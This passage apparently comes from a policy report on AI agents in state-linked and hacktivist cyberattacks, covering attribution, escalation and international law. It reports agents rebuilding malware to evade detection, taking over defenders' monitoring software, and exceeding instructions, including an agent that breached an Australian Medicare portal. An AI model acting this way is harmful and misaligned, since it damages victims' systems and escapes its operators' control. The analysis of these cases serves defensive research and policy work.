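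In the other campaign, Vapor Panda aimed ARTEX at more than 200 organisations. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) lists extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, a probable one at a third, and a break-in at an interior ministry in the Middle East. The headline of Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026) gives 140 compromised targets, while The Hacker News reports that the attackers got far enough to plant malware at nine. The two sources probably define a compromise differently, and the lower figure is the safer guide to serious harm.

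As far as the published accounts show, neither group posed as activists. Both were spying, and spies prefer that nobody claims the attack. These campaigns therefore support the argument that states can use agents well. The further claim that states will pass off such attacks as the work of hacktivists is still a prediction, based on what states did before they had agents.

### From toleration to direct control

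"State-backed" can describe very different relationships, and each one leaves different evidence.

| Tie | What the state does | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Toleration | Knows about the group and leaves it alone | Police ignore public boasts and foreign requests for help |
| Encouragement | Praises attacks or calls for volunteers | Officials' own statements |
| Funding | Pays for servers, tools or people | Payment records, informants |
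| Direction | Chooses targets or timing | Intercepted messages, testimony |
| Front persona | Runs the group's accounts itself | Servers, accounts or stolen data shared with a known state team |

Evidence that a state tolerates or encourages hacktivists is often public. For example, Ukraine's digital minister asked for volunteers to join the IT Army two days after Russia invaded. Evidence that a state funds or directs hacktivists is mostly secret, so outsiders usually have to rely on a government's claims. Separate legal tests determine how much support makes a state responsible for an attack.

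Contractors make a state's involvement even harder to trace. Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that changed the sites' political slant depending on who was paying. Some of the content suggested a customer with an interest in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but Anthropic could not identify one and found no evidence that any government directed the work. A state that hired hackers in the same way could keep its own staff and servers out of the attack.

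### Cyber Army of Russia Reborn

Cyber Army of Russia Reborn (CARR), which US prosecutors accuse of damaging American water systems, is a useful Russian example because investigators have published several independent kinds of evidence about it. In 2024 Google's security researchers reported that someone had set up CARR's YouTube channel from a server that Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, also used. The prosecutors allege that an online identity associated with at least one military intelligence officer told CARR's leaders what kinds of victims to attack, and that the officer's organisation paid for the group's access to DDoS services.

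The server suggests that the unit was involved in the group's publicity, while the payments and instructions show that it funded and directed the group. None of this proves that officers carried out the attacks themselves, and there is some evidence that they didn't. The FBI, CISA and the NSA found that in September 2024 CARR's administrators became unhappy with the support and money they were getting from military intelligence, and helped start a new group called Z-Pentest. Officers running a front persona would have had no reason to quarrel with their sponsor over money. CARR looks more like a real group that a state founded, paid and assigned targets, though no court has yet tested the allegations.

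### Handala and the people who borrow its name

Handala takes its name from a Palestinian cartoon character and presents itself as a pro-Palestinian group, but there is a strong case that it is an Iranian front. In March 2026 the US Justice Department seized web domains that Handala used and said that Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security was behind them. The security company Check Point had already tied Handala to a team it calls Void Manticore, which had attacked Albania and Israel under other names with similar methods and destructive software. A team that changes its slogans but keeps the same methods is probably using activism as a cover.

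The evidence is much harder to interpret for groups around Handala. DomainTools' *MrHex* examines a set of online personas that began in December 2025 with a shop for stolen data. By autumn 2026 they were running a searchable archive of what they said were US Army, US police and Israeli police records, and claiming attacks on American industrial sites. They call Handala their "brothers", and on 30 September one of them wrote that Handala had given the group material on Israeli and American targets to pass on.

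DomainTools found that records for one of the early sites pointed to an Iranian hosting company, and that another site's mail service ran on a network that Iranian websites also use. As DomainTools acknowledges, this doesn't prove that the operators are in Iran or that the government controls them, because anyone can rent an Iranian server. The sites also shared a pair of name servers, which DomainTools treats as weak evidence on its own but more convincing alongside the shared personas and victim data. This evidence links the sites to each other but not to a government ministry.

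The only leaks in the archive that DomainTools could verify were mailboxes that Handala and another Iranian persona, CyberAv3ngers, had already released. Anyone who had downloaded those could republish them. The personas kept selling data, including a 200-gigabyte collection of supposed US government files for $10,800. They also opened a Telegram channel named after the intelligence arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a different organisation from the ministry that the United States says runs Handala.

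DomainTools suggests that the move into industrial systems may reflect direction by Handala. The evidence fits about as well with a simpler explanation, that the group are criminals who sympathise with Iran or use a famous name to help sales. Their most credible evidence of an attack is a screen recording of a control panel at what seems to be a petroleum site. It appears to show real access, but DomainTools found no sign that anyone stopped a pump, and could not confirm the explosion and pipeline contamination that the group claimed elsewhere.

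### How investigators trace an attack

Investigators usually start with technical traces on the victim's machines, such as login records, commands and malicious files. They compare these with earlier incidents and group matching ones under a label like Storm-0940. At this stage the label means only that the same people were probably responsible. Investigators then look into which servers the attackers used, who registered the domains, how they paid and what else ran on the same machines.

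Investigators next look for clues about the people. Comments in code, keyboard settings and spelling mistakes can reveal a language. The times when attackers type commands, stop for lunch and take holidays can suggest a time zone and a country. The choice of victims suggests who would benefit. Anthropic's account of a group it calls GTG-20006 combines several of these clues. One operator spoke Russian and used a recognisable nickname, and the group's methods resembled those of Russian spies. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, concentrated in Ukraine and Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. Anthropic linked it to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

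None of this normally shows who gave an order. To find out, governments rely on intercepted messages, informants and their own access to the attackers' computers. Analysts weigh the rival explanations and state how confident they are, and ministers then make the political decision whether to name anyone. A government may be certain and still stay silent because the accusation would expose a source, upset a trade negotiation or oblige it to respond.

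Several modest clues can make up for the loss of a strong one. In the earlier example, agents had reduced the odds of a state attack to 3 to 4. Two more clues, each ten times as likely if a state was responsible, would raise them to 300 to 4, or almost 99%. This calculation works only if the clues are independent. A Russian comment and a Russian keyboard setting in the same file may not be, because one person who wanted to mislead could have planted both.

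### Two false flags

In April 2015, attackers calling themselves the CyberCaliphate took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and filled its social media pages with propaganda for Islamic State. Within about two months, researchers at the security company FireEye noticed that the CyberCaliphate's website shared infrastructure with APT28, a Russian military intelligence group. France did not formally blame Russian military intelligence until April 2025.

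Olympic Destroyer, the malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, contained false clues about who made it. Parts of it resembled the work of North Korean hackers, as some analysts noted. The security company Kaspersky then examined a hidden record of the tools used to build the program. The record exactly matched the one in a known North Korean sample but did not match the program that contained it, which showed that someone had copied it in. In October 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

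Investigators saw through both deceptions because the attackers had forged some clues and neglected others. The CyberCaliphate's slogans fit the group it claimed to be, but its servers did not. Agents could make forgery easier, since a model can write Korean comments or jihadist slogans on request. It is less clear that they would help with the clues the attackers neglected.

Writing style is another clue that people find hard to control. In 2025 Check Point compared the topics and wording of thousands of public messages from dozens of hacktivist accounts. If two supposedly separate groups share habits of vocabulary and punctuation, one team may be writing for both, and a sudden change within one account may mean a new person has taken over. The method is well suited to front personas because they have to publish to be noticed. However, anyone can now ask a language model to rewrite their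 posts, which can hide these habits.

At least one state operator already uses AI to disguise who wrote its material. Anthropic removed a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic who used Claude to write pro-Russian material for a local radio station. The operator had the model remove the formatting habits that make text look machine-written, and presented the output as the work of Central African journalists. The operation also exported messages from pro-Russian Telegram channels to analyse and copy their style.

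### Which clues agents weaken

An attacker's working hours are now much less useful for tracing an attack. Microsoft, quoted by Burke, notes that agents can work around the clock, including weekends and holidays. If an intrusion never pauses, its timing doesn't reveal the attacker's time zone. The people who instruct the agents still sleep, but the victim doesn't see their instructions and so can't tell when they were sent.

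Malware is also becoming a less reliable clue to who is behind an attack. GTG-20006's agents checked whether security products detected the group's tools, and rebuilt any that were detected until they no longer were. Analysts link incidents partly by finding the same code in each, so a group that rewrites its code every few days is harder to track.

Investigators also learn very little about an attacker from the use of ARTEX, because different groups share the framework. Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda both used it, and so did the attackers in CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), who stole data from financial institutions and whom CrowdStrike could not identify. The Hacker News cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX consoles visible on the internet between June and November 2026, some of which belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

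In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could imitate particular state groups. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the published profiles of three Russian groups, one Chinese and one North Korean, and had it attack two cyber ranges defended by AI agents. In all 20 experiments, whichever group they were imitating, the attackers began by scanning the network, listing its services and guessing passwords. On the simulated company network, they always took over several machines, and 55 to 80% of the techniques they used appeared in the profile of the group they were imitating. On a better-segmented military network, they made almost no progress, and their attacks differed little from group to group.

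The paper's conclusion that anyone with a capable model could now fake a state group's signature goes further than its results. Many groups share the same common techniques, so a high match with one group's profile is weak evidence of imitation unless the agents matched the other groups' profiles much less well. The agents also used at most about a third of the relevant techniques in each profile. They didn't use custom malware or encrypted control channels, or cover their tracks, all of which analysts would look for in a real state operation. One model carried out all the attacks, and several of the researchers work for a company that builds such agents.

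The more convincing result is that the agents all looked alike. In eight of the ten company experiments, they took over the defenders' own monitoring software and used it to issue commands, a tactic that was not in any group's profile. An investigator would have learned that an AI agent was probably responsible, but very little about who had sent it. If all attackers look alike, a state can hide among hacktivists without imitating any particular group.

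### A case with one clue

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a system it named exploit_agent. The system watches widely used software for security updates, works out what each update fixes, writes an attack on the flaw and launches it against sites that have not yet installed the update. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google's analysts believe this was the first attack to run from start to finish without human involvement.

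Google attributed the operation to Russian speakers because the code contained Russian comments, including a reminder to put API keys in a settings file instead of pasting them into a chat. It didn't name a group or state, which seems right, because well over 100 million people in several countries speak Russian as a first language, and a model can write comments in any language its operator requests. The reminder about keys looks more like a routine instruction than something planted for investigators, but it may identify whoever wrote the tool, who wasn't necessarily the person who used it.

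The other evidence does not clearly show what kind of attacker was responsible. The victims included French media, entertainment and education websites, which could interest a government, a criminal or an activist. GTG-50029 attacked media outlets in the same year, and nobody has linked that hacktivist to Russia. One of the scripts removed other attackers' backdoors from compromised servers, which suggests competition for access and perhaps a criminal motive. Ten years ago, investigators would have taken the skill needed to turn security updates into working attacks as a strong hint of a state, but here it does little to rule out other kinds of attacker.

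### What agents give away

Agents also create evidence. Otto reports that the tools Google studied trade stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. In experiments by Balassone and colleagues, scanning and password guessing usually alerted the defenders, sometimes within ten minutes, but in a few cases the defenders never noticed the attack. These traces help defenders respond and give investigators more to study, but they don't necessarily make the attacker easier to identify.

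Investigators learn more from attackers' carelessness. Vapor Panda's control server intermittently exposed the group's tools, target files and transcripts of the agents' work, and CrowdStrike recovered some of the transcripts. The operator of BOSSAI left an even larger archive open. Running many agents means maintaining servers, logs and shared memory, and an attacker who asks an agent to set them up may not know what is visible from outside. A well-trained state team should make fewer such mistakes than a volunteer, but Vapor Panda shows that state teams make them too.

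Defenders can also use decoys to identify the model and software behind an attack. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that offer something useful to an attacker, such as passwords, but first require the agent to do work that helps identify it. One asks the agent to name its model and write a few short reports. Another delays its reply for 150 seconds and records how the agent's software reacts. Across 15 models, the decoys identified the model correctly in about 90% of runs. A separate test identified which of four harnesses was in use 92% of the time.

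Most of that success came from agents that named their model. When the researchers relied on behaviour alone, they identified the right model in 36 to 54% of runs, depending on the decoy and the test. That is far better than guessing among 15 models but too weak to support an accusation. Agents told to lie about their model still left useful traces in their writing.

Pasquini and colleagues state that their method identifies what carried out an attack, not who was behind it. It could still help investigators decide where to look next. If the attack ran on a commercial model, the company that runs it may have a record.

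### The logs of AI companies

Investigators used to see only what an attacker did on the victim's systems. An AI company can also see what the attacker asked for, in which language and at what time of day, and which plans failed. Agents hide their operators' working hours from the victim, but the timing of the instructions should still reveal them. Anthropic placed the operators of the espionage group GTG-10007 in the Chinese city of Changsha and found that two were undergraduates there. It does not explain how it learned this, but few victims' records would contain such information.

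The case from the Central African Republic shows how such records can help trace an operation to a state. Researchers at INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, who investigate Russian influence in Africa, gave Anthropic a tip and independently confirmed who the people in the network were. Anthropic then concluded that the operator worked for Politology, an organisation that analysts believe Russia's foreign intelligence service has controlled since late 2023. The logs of what he was making and the researchers' knowledge of the people and institutions around him were more convincing together than either would have been alone.

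These records have large gaps. Anthropic has not publicly named the person behind GTG-50029, whose entire campaign ran on stolen API keys. Operators also hide their identities with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, or buy access from resellers who trade in stolen accounts. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no AI company has logs of what they did. A careful state team can afford the hardware for this, so the logs may be most useful for identifying the independent activists and careless contractors whom a state would like to blame.

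Outsiders also can't check the evidence. A company decides which cases to publish and how much to reveal, and it may have customers, investors or a government to consider. Even with complete logs, investigators can identify only the person at the keyboard, but disputes over a front persona are usually about who pays and instructs that person. Investigators learn that from bank records, informants and intercepted messages, as they did for CARR, and using AI agents does little to hide any of these.

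Recent cases give some reason to doubt that agents have made states much harder to catch. CrowdStrike saw Vapor Panda's campaign begin on 17 October 2026 and published its attribution 12 days later. Microsoft named Storm-0940 within about two months of the first attacks. However, both companies had the advantage of already knowing the groups, and Bot Mutiny notes that neither CrowdStrike's account of Vapor Panda nor the press report on it cites confirmation from a government or a victim. A new persona would be much harder to trace if it had no history, ran a common framework on its own hardware and claimed an attack that a volunteer might have managed. Investigators might still identify who was behind it eventually, but a government deciding how to respond in the first week would have very little evidence.

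## Whether such groups could worsen a conflict between states

Governments have usually responded mildly to hacking, even when another state's spies were behind it, and most researchers who study the subject expect that to continue. Their evidence comes mainly from cases in which one state attacked another and people made the decisions. Hacktivist groups are not states, and autonomous AI agents can make some decisions without a person.

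*Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) defines escalation as a meaningful increase in the nature or intensity of a conflict, which happens when one side crosses a line that at least one of them considers critical. Escalation can stay within cyberspace, for instance if a country responds to the blocking of a website by wiping a ministry's computers. It can also lead to armed force, which is far more serious and far rarer.

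### Four routes to escalation

A hacktivist attack could worsen a conflict in at least four ways, and each depends on several things going wrong together.

| Route | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| A victim blames the wrong state | The attack is serious, the evidence misleads investigators, and the government acts before anyone corrects the mistake |
| A group does more damage than its patron wanted | A state backs the group, the victim knows or suspects this, and the victim holds that state responsible for all of the damage |
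| An agent exceeds its operator's instructions | The agent can reach something more dangerous than the target, nobody stops it in time, and the victim thinks the result was deliberate |
| A group breaks a ceasefire or exposes a secret operation | The group ignores its government's wishes, the other side blames the government anyway, and leaders feel they have to respond |

If each of the three conditions held independently in one out of five serious attacks, all three would hold in fewer than one in a hundred (0.2³ = 0.8%). But agents could greatly increase the number of attacks, and the conditions are not independent. In a crisis, leaders have little evidence, feel pressure to act and expect the worst of each other, which makes all three conditions more likely.

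Hacktivists could worsen a conflict by exposing a secret operation. States often keep hidden access to each other's networks, and a government that finds an intruder may prefer to deal with it quietly. It could no longer do so if a hacktivist broke into the same network and published what was there. An agent could also worsen a conflict by accident. If a system like exploit_agent, which removed other attackers' backdoors, deleted one that belonged to an intelligence service, that service might conclude that the other state was shutting it out ahead of an attack. No public case of this is known.

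### Why hacking has seldom led to war

Borghard and Lonergan give four reasons why states rarely escalate through hacking. A state may not have access to the right target when a crisis begins, because gaining it can take months. The effects are uncertain and often temporary. Using a hacking tool reveals it, so the state may lose both the tool and the intelligence it was collecting through the same access. The damage is also rarely severe enough to justify responding with armed force.

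These arguments rest on how the technology works and are supported by other researchers' data. Borghard and Lonergan cite a survey of incidents between 2000 and 2014, which found that rivals mostly responded at about the same level as the original attack. In *The Cyber Escalation Fallacy*, Lonergan (2022) adds that hundreds of incidents between hostile states have never led to war. For example, North Korea carried out at least four major cyberattacks on South Korea, and the South did little more than say who was responsible.

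That is a strong record, but it doesn't rule out a small risk of war. If "hundreds" means 300, zero wars is still statistically compatible with a risk of up to about 1% per incident. A risk that large would matter if serious incidents became ten times as common.

Survey experiments suggest that the public also treats hacking as less serious than other attacks. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks that did the same damage by different means. Many of the about 1,000 people surveyed would not support even digital retaliation for a cyberattack as damaging as an airstrike, according to Marks (2019) in *The Cybersecurity 202*. According to Good Authority, 42% were willing to order airstrikes after a cyberattack that killed thousands, compared with 55% after a conventional attack and 62% after a nuclear one.

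Kreps and Schneider call this a "firebreak", a gap that keeps a conflict in cyberspace from spreading. But the gap in these figures is only 13 points, and a president who wanted to respond to a cyberattack with bombing would start with the support of two in five people. *Warring from the virtual to the real*, an earlier experiment by Kreps and Das, found that American deaths greatly increased support for airstrikes. Agreement between the two parties about who was responsible had a smaller effect but raised support for a wider range of responses.

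The Monkey Cage (2018) describes another experiment, in which 800 people recruited online responded to a hypothetical crisis. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% preferred a more aggressive response. The respondents had no intelligence briefing, no rivals who might call them weak and no responsibility for the result. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, also objects to the stronger claim that cyber operations calm crises, because the studies behind that claim were not designed to test it.

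Healey and Jervis (2020) make the main opposing case in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*. They accept that hacking has mostly let states release pressure. In June 2019, for example, President Trump cancelled airstrikes on Iran that might have killed 150 people, and allowed a cyber operation instead. But they argue that this worked because both sides wanted to avoid war. In an acute crisis, each side may expect to gain by striking first, and may fear losing its hidden access to the other's networks if it waits. Hacking could then push them towards war.

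Healey and Jervis also interpret the survey results differently. They argue that an enemy has more reason to try a deadly cyberattack if Americans wouldn't respond to it forcefully.

Healey and Jervis's evidence for a dangerous trend is weaker than their argument about crises. They compare four years spaced a decade apart and note that the central US cyber force grew from 25 people in 1998 to at least 6,200 in 2018. Armed forces would have hired many of those people anyway as more of the world moved online. Healey and Jervis consider this objection and reject it because governments kept justifying their actions by pointing to what their rivals had done.

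Hackers with suspected links to Russia disrupted Viasat's satellite internet service at the start of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia had been massing troops for months, though, and nobody thinks the hack caused the invasion. Lonergan points out that the disruption was temporary and did little to stop the Ukrainian military from communicating. The case is much stronger evidence that states use cyberattacks early in a war than that such attacks start wars.

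### What changes when the attacker is not a state

Hacktivists lack several of the reasons that Borghard and Lonergan give for states' restraint. An intelligence service hesitates to reveal a tool it might need later, but a hacktivist usually wants publicity and may have no other use for the tool. A state in a crisis also needs access to a particular target, such as an enemy's air defences, while a hacktivist can attack any vulnerable system and use an AI agent to search for one quickly.

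Borghard and Lonergan expect a conflict in cyberspace to slow down while each side rebuilds the access it has lost, which gives leaders time to talk. Agents could shorten these pauses, and independent groups may not pause when governments do. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to discuss cyber incidents over a link they had built to reduce nuclear risks. A government can use such a link to deny responsibility for an attack, but it can't promise that groups outside its control will stop.

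The argument about limited damage still holds for most hacktivists, who have less skill and worse access than states. But it is weaker than in 2019, when Borghard and Lonergan wrote that no one had reportedly died as a direct result of a cyberattack. In 2025 a London hospital trust confirmed that a delayed blood test during a 2024 ransomware attack by criminals, not a state, had contributed to a patient's death.

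States may also be more willing to use force against hackers who have no army. Borghard and Lonergan found two cases of a state answering hacking with force: an American drone campaign against the Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli airstrike on Hamas hackers in 2019. Neither response widened the conflict, and Healey and Jervis note that the Hamas building was empty when it was hit because of an earlier warning. Both groups were already at war with the state that attacked them, and neither could hit back very hard. A strike on volunteers living in a hostile country with an army would be far riskier, because that country would probably treat it as an attack on itself.

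*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) predicts that fear of escalation would probably still restrain states that use such agents, but that criminals and less capable states would gain access as costs fell. If hacktivists also gain access, they will have more ways to start a crisis between states, and they have the least to lose from one.

### Blaming the wrong state

Governments have suspected the wrong attacker before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, intruders entered dozens of American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but the hackers were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had advised them. Investigators found them within weeks, and the United States did not attack Iraq over the intrusions.

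The Panama Papers leak is a closer parallel with hacktivism, and it had more serious consequences. In 2016 journalists published stories based on these millions of leaked files about offshore companies, and some of the stories embarrassed people close to Vladimir Putin. The anonymous source of the files denied working for any government. Healey and Jervis recount that, according to US intelligence, Putin was convinced the leak was an American covert action and interfered in that year's US election partly because of it. This account comes from the country he attacked, and he had other motives, but it suggests that a leader can retaliate against a state for a leak without proof that the state was responsible, and that the retaliation can stay well short of war.

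Better AI tools for volunteers should make a careful government slower to retaliate. A government gains something by punishing the guilty state and pays a price if it punishes an innocent one, so it should retaliate only if:

probability of guilt > cost of a mistake ÷ (cost of a mistake + benefit of punishing the guilty)

If retaliating wrongly does four times as much harm as retaliating correctly does good, a government should retaliate only when it is more than 80% sure that a state was behind the attack. In the earlier attribution example, the probability that a state was behind a sophisticated attack fell from 93% to 43% once volunteers could carry out such attacks too, so a government that would have retaliated before should now wait. A government that still assumes only states can carry out sophisticated attacks will continue to retaliate, and it will be wrong much more often.

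This restraint can encourage more attacks. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) model several possible attackers and a defender who can't be sure which one is guilty. In their model, if one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects the others less, and they become bolder too. Suppose two states and a hacktivist movement each carry out ten similar attacks a year, and the defender has no other clues. Each has a one-in-three chance of being behind any given attack. If AI agents let the hacktivists carry out 80 a year, the chance for each state falls to 10%, and either can attack with less fear of punishment.

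An Atlantic Council analysis argues, more optimistically, that uncertainty can give both sides room to step back from a crisis. That depends on the victim wanting to step back. A leader looking for a reason to attack may use evidence that nobody can disprove as justification.

### Hacktivists in four conflicts

The IT Army of Ukraine is the largest test so far of what happens when a government invites volunteers to join a war. Lonergan estimates that it had about 400,000 people in its first weeks. They mostly flooded Russian websites with traffic, including those of banks and government services. In June 2022 an attack on the admission system of an economic forum in St Petersburg delayed a speech by Putin by more than an hour. Russia's foreign ministry warned that month that Western activity in cyberspace was raising the risk of a direct military clash, but Russia took no known military action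 against a NATO country in response. Russia was already bombing Ukraine, so it would be very hard to tell whether the volunteers had provoked any particular strike.

Pro-Russian groups' attacks on NATO members are more informative because those countries are not at war with Russia. On 23 and 24 June 2025, during the alliance's summit in The Hague, NoName057(16) flooded Dutch and NATO websites with traffic. On the second day, a fire damaged about 30 railway cables in the Netherlands, and the group hinted that it was responsible for the disruption. Dutch officials said the fire might be sabotage, according to CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (June 2025)* (2025), a summary by the cybersecurity service for EU institutions. A group that claims credit for someone else's sabotage could easily mislead a government about who was responsible.

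European governments have treated these groups as a problem for police and diplomats. They have arrested suspected members and imposed sanctions, and even the opening of a dam valve in Norway did not lead to a military response. NATO says its promise of collective defence applies in cyberspace but, as Lonergan notes, has not made clear what kind of attack would trigger it. This vagueness may deter attackers, but it also means hacktivists can't know which attacks would lead to a collective response.

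During the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a group called Predatory Sparrow, which many analysts link to Israel, said it had destroyed data at Iran's Bank Sepah. A day later it took about $90 million in cryptocurrency from the Iranian exchange Nobitex and sent it to addresses from which nobody could recover it. Israel has never confirmed a connection. According to the Jerusalem Post's summary of a report by the security company KELA, many poorly resourced pro-Iranian groups flooded websites with traffic and leaked data, while attacks on Iran were fewer and did more damage.

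CERT-EU reports that Iran shut down its internet during the Israeli strikes. The shutdown may have disrupted ordinary life more than most of the hacking did. The two countries were already exchanging missiles, and there is no public evidence that either struck harder because of a hack.

Hacking did not restart the conflict after the ceasefire began. CERT-EU noted that on 30 June, six days into the ceasefire, US agencies warned that Iranian-affiliated hackers and hacktivists might continue to attack. When the United States later acted against Handala, it seized web domains.

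Healey and Jervis say their theory should apply to India and Pakistan, among other pairs of rivals. In May 2025 the two countries exchanged air and missile strikes for four days after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Pro-Pakistan hackers claimed to have broken into more than 100 Indian organisations. The security company CloudSEK found that most of the claims it examined were exaggerated or false, and that websites that went down usually recovered within minutes. Police in the Indian state of Maharashtra counted about 1.5 million attacks, of which 150 succeeded.

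The false claims may have been more dangerous than the attacks. During the fighting, Pakistani media reported that a cyberattack had shut down 70% of India's power grid. The Indian government denied this, but a commander who could not check such a report might see the supposed attack as preparation for a larger strike. The ceasefire of 10 May held, although the Maharashtra police said that hacking continued at a lower level.

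These conflicts are evidence against the idea that hacktivists easily start or restart wars. They are weaker evidence about a tense peace between two armed rivals, because three of the four involved states that were already fighting, and nobody has shown that AI agents carried out the attacks described here. They do suggest that governments can ignore a lot of hacking when it does little damage, but this would be harder if agents made the attacks more harmful as well as more numerous.

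### When an agent exceeds its instructions

*When AI Agents Attack*, a 2026 paper by Csernatoni and Pawlak for the think tank Carnegie Europe, warns that an agent might choose a target or expand an operation in a way its operator never intended. The paper traces this problem to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for reaching a goal. A model trained this way may use any method that works, including one that violates the intent of its instructions.

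In the best-known recent example, which did not involve hacktivists, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026. The government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Australia and the United States are allies, and a known company could explain what had happened. If an anonymous volunteer's agent did the same to a hostile country, the person responsible might never come forward.

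Hacking campaigns have produced milder signs of the same problem. At the Mexican water utility, Claude identified a route to the control systems, although the attacker had shown no interest in them. The BOSSAI agents, by contrast, skipped a military base because it was outside their task. Both cases suggest that operators can't reliably predict what an agent will treat as part of its task.

An agent's mistake could cause an international crisis only if it did serious damage and the victim thought a state had intended it. Csernatoni and Pawlak propose shared channels for reporting unusual agent behaviour, partly so that governments can tell an isolated malfunction from the start of a campaign.

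### When a state answers for private hackers

International law does not normally hold a state responsible for what private people do. The main exceptions are in the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments often treat them as a statement of existing law.

Under Article 8, a state is responsible for a harmful act if the person or group that committed it was acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice has interpreted "control" strictly. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but ruled that this support alone did not make the United States responsible for their abuses. For that, the United States would have needed effective control of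 the operations in which the abuses took place. A state that only pays for a hacktivist group's servers may therefore avoid responsibility for the group's attacks, although the payments could break other rules. The case against the state is much stronger if its officials choose the target.

Article 11 covers acts that a state adopts as its own afterwards. In 1979 Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran. Iran's leaders approved the seizure and decided to keep the hostages, and the International Court of Justice ruled that this had turned the occupation into an act of the state. Ordinary praise is not enough, so a minister who calls hackers patriots has probably not made their attack the state's own, but one who says "we did this and will continue until you surrender" may have.

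Governments disagree about whether a state must also stop private hackers on its territory. In 1949 the International Court of Justice ruled that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. France, the Netherlands and some other countries consider this duty binding in cyberspace, but the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel have questioned whether it is. United Nations members have agreed on a similar principle, but only as a voluntary norm.

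Even if the duty is binding, it requires a state to act only if the state knows about the harm and can reasonably stop it. An agent could finish an attack overnight, before the police in its operator's country heard of it. The duty would then apply mostly to what the state did next, such as investigating, preserving evidence and preventing another attack.

A state that retaliates against the wrong country for a cyberattack takes a legal risk as well as a political one. International law lets a state respond to an unlawful act with non-forcible measures that would otherwise be unlawful, but only against the state responsible, so the same measures against the wrong country would be unlawful. A state can use force in self-defence only against an armed attack. Lawyers usually judge whether a cyberattack qualifies by comparing its scale and effects with those of a conventional armed attack, and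 flooding a website with traffic would not qualify.

*The Misleading Analogy of Cyberwar* (2026) argues that war is a poor model for the actors and purposes in cyberspace. That seems right for most hacktivism, which police and courts can handle, but the law of war still applies when a hacktivist joins an actual war.

### Civilian hackers in wartime

In an armed conflict, soldiers must not attack civilians, except while those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting. Under 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, a civilian's act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to harm military operations or to kill, injure or destroy, if it causes that harm directly, and if the civilian intends it to help one side against the other. Disabling an army's communications could therefore make a civilian a lawful target, while defacing a shop's website would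 not.

Agents make it harder to decide when participation ends. Governments wrote the rule thinking of people who pick up a weapon and later put it down. If a volunteer starts an agent on Monday and it attacks military networks until Friday, it is unclear whether the volunteer is taking part all week, even while asleep. The volunteer could stop the agent at any time, which is an argument for counting the whole week. But counting it would let an army kill someone for something they did days ago, which the time limit is supposed to prevent.

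In October 2023 two ICRC advisers published eight rules for civilian hackers in wartime. In paraphrase, hackers should:

1. not attack civilian targets;
2. not use tools that spread automatically and damage military and civilian systems indiscriminately;
3. do everything feasible to limit harm to civilians when they attack a military target;
4. leave medical and humanitarian facilities alone;
5. not attack anything that people need to survive, or that could release dangerous forces, such as a dam;
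6. not threaten violence to terrorise civilians;
7. not encourage others to break the law of war;
8. follow these rules even if the enemy does not.

The rules restate existing law in simple language and have no enforcement mechanism of their own. A leader of the pro-Russian group Killnet dismissed them, but told the BBC a few days later that the group would comply. The IT Army made a similar promise. Both groups were known mostly for flooding banks and other civilian services with traffic, which seems hard to reconcile with the first rule, although lawyers disagree about whether a temporary outage counts as an "attack".

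Agents make the second and third rules especially hard to follow. An agent that chooses its own route from one machine to the next may be as unpredictable to its operator as a worm, although it isn't one. Agents are also most useful to people who don't understand the target network, and those people can't do much to limit harm to civilians.

### One attack on a hospital

Suppose State A is at war with State B. A volunteer who supports A and lives in neutral State C tells an agent to disrupt a company that supplies B's army, then leaves it running unsupervised overnight. The company also manages patient records for a hospital. The agent locks those records too, the hospital has to divert ambulances, and a patient dies. The next morning, before news of the hospital attack gets out, a minister in A congratulates "our cyber volunteers".

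State A is probably not responsible under Article 8, because nobody there instructed the volunteer. The minister's remark probably doesn't make it responsible under Article 11 either, because the minister praised volunteers in general and did not know about the hospital. If the minister learned of the death and then claimed the whole attack for the government, State A could become responsible.

If one of A's intelligence officers had picked the company as a target, the lawyers would ask whether locking the hospital's records was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. B would argue that damage to a shared computer system is a predictable result of attacking it. If the officer had run the agent personally, A would almost certainly be responsible, because under Article 7 a state answers for its officials even when they exceed their orders. A could not avoid responsibility by saying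 that the software had gone too far.

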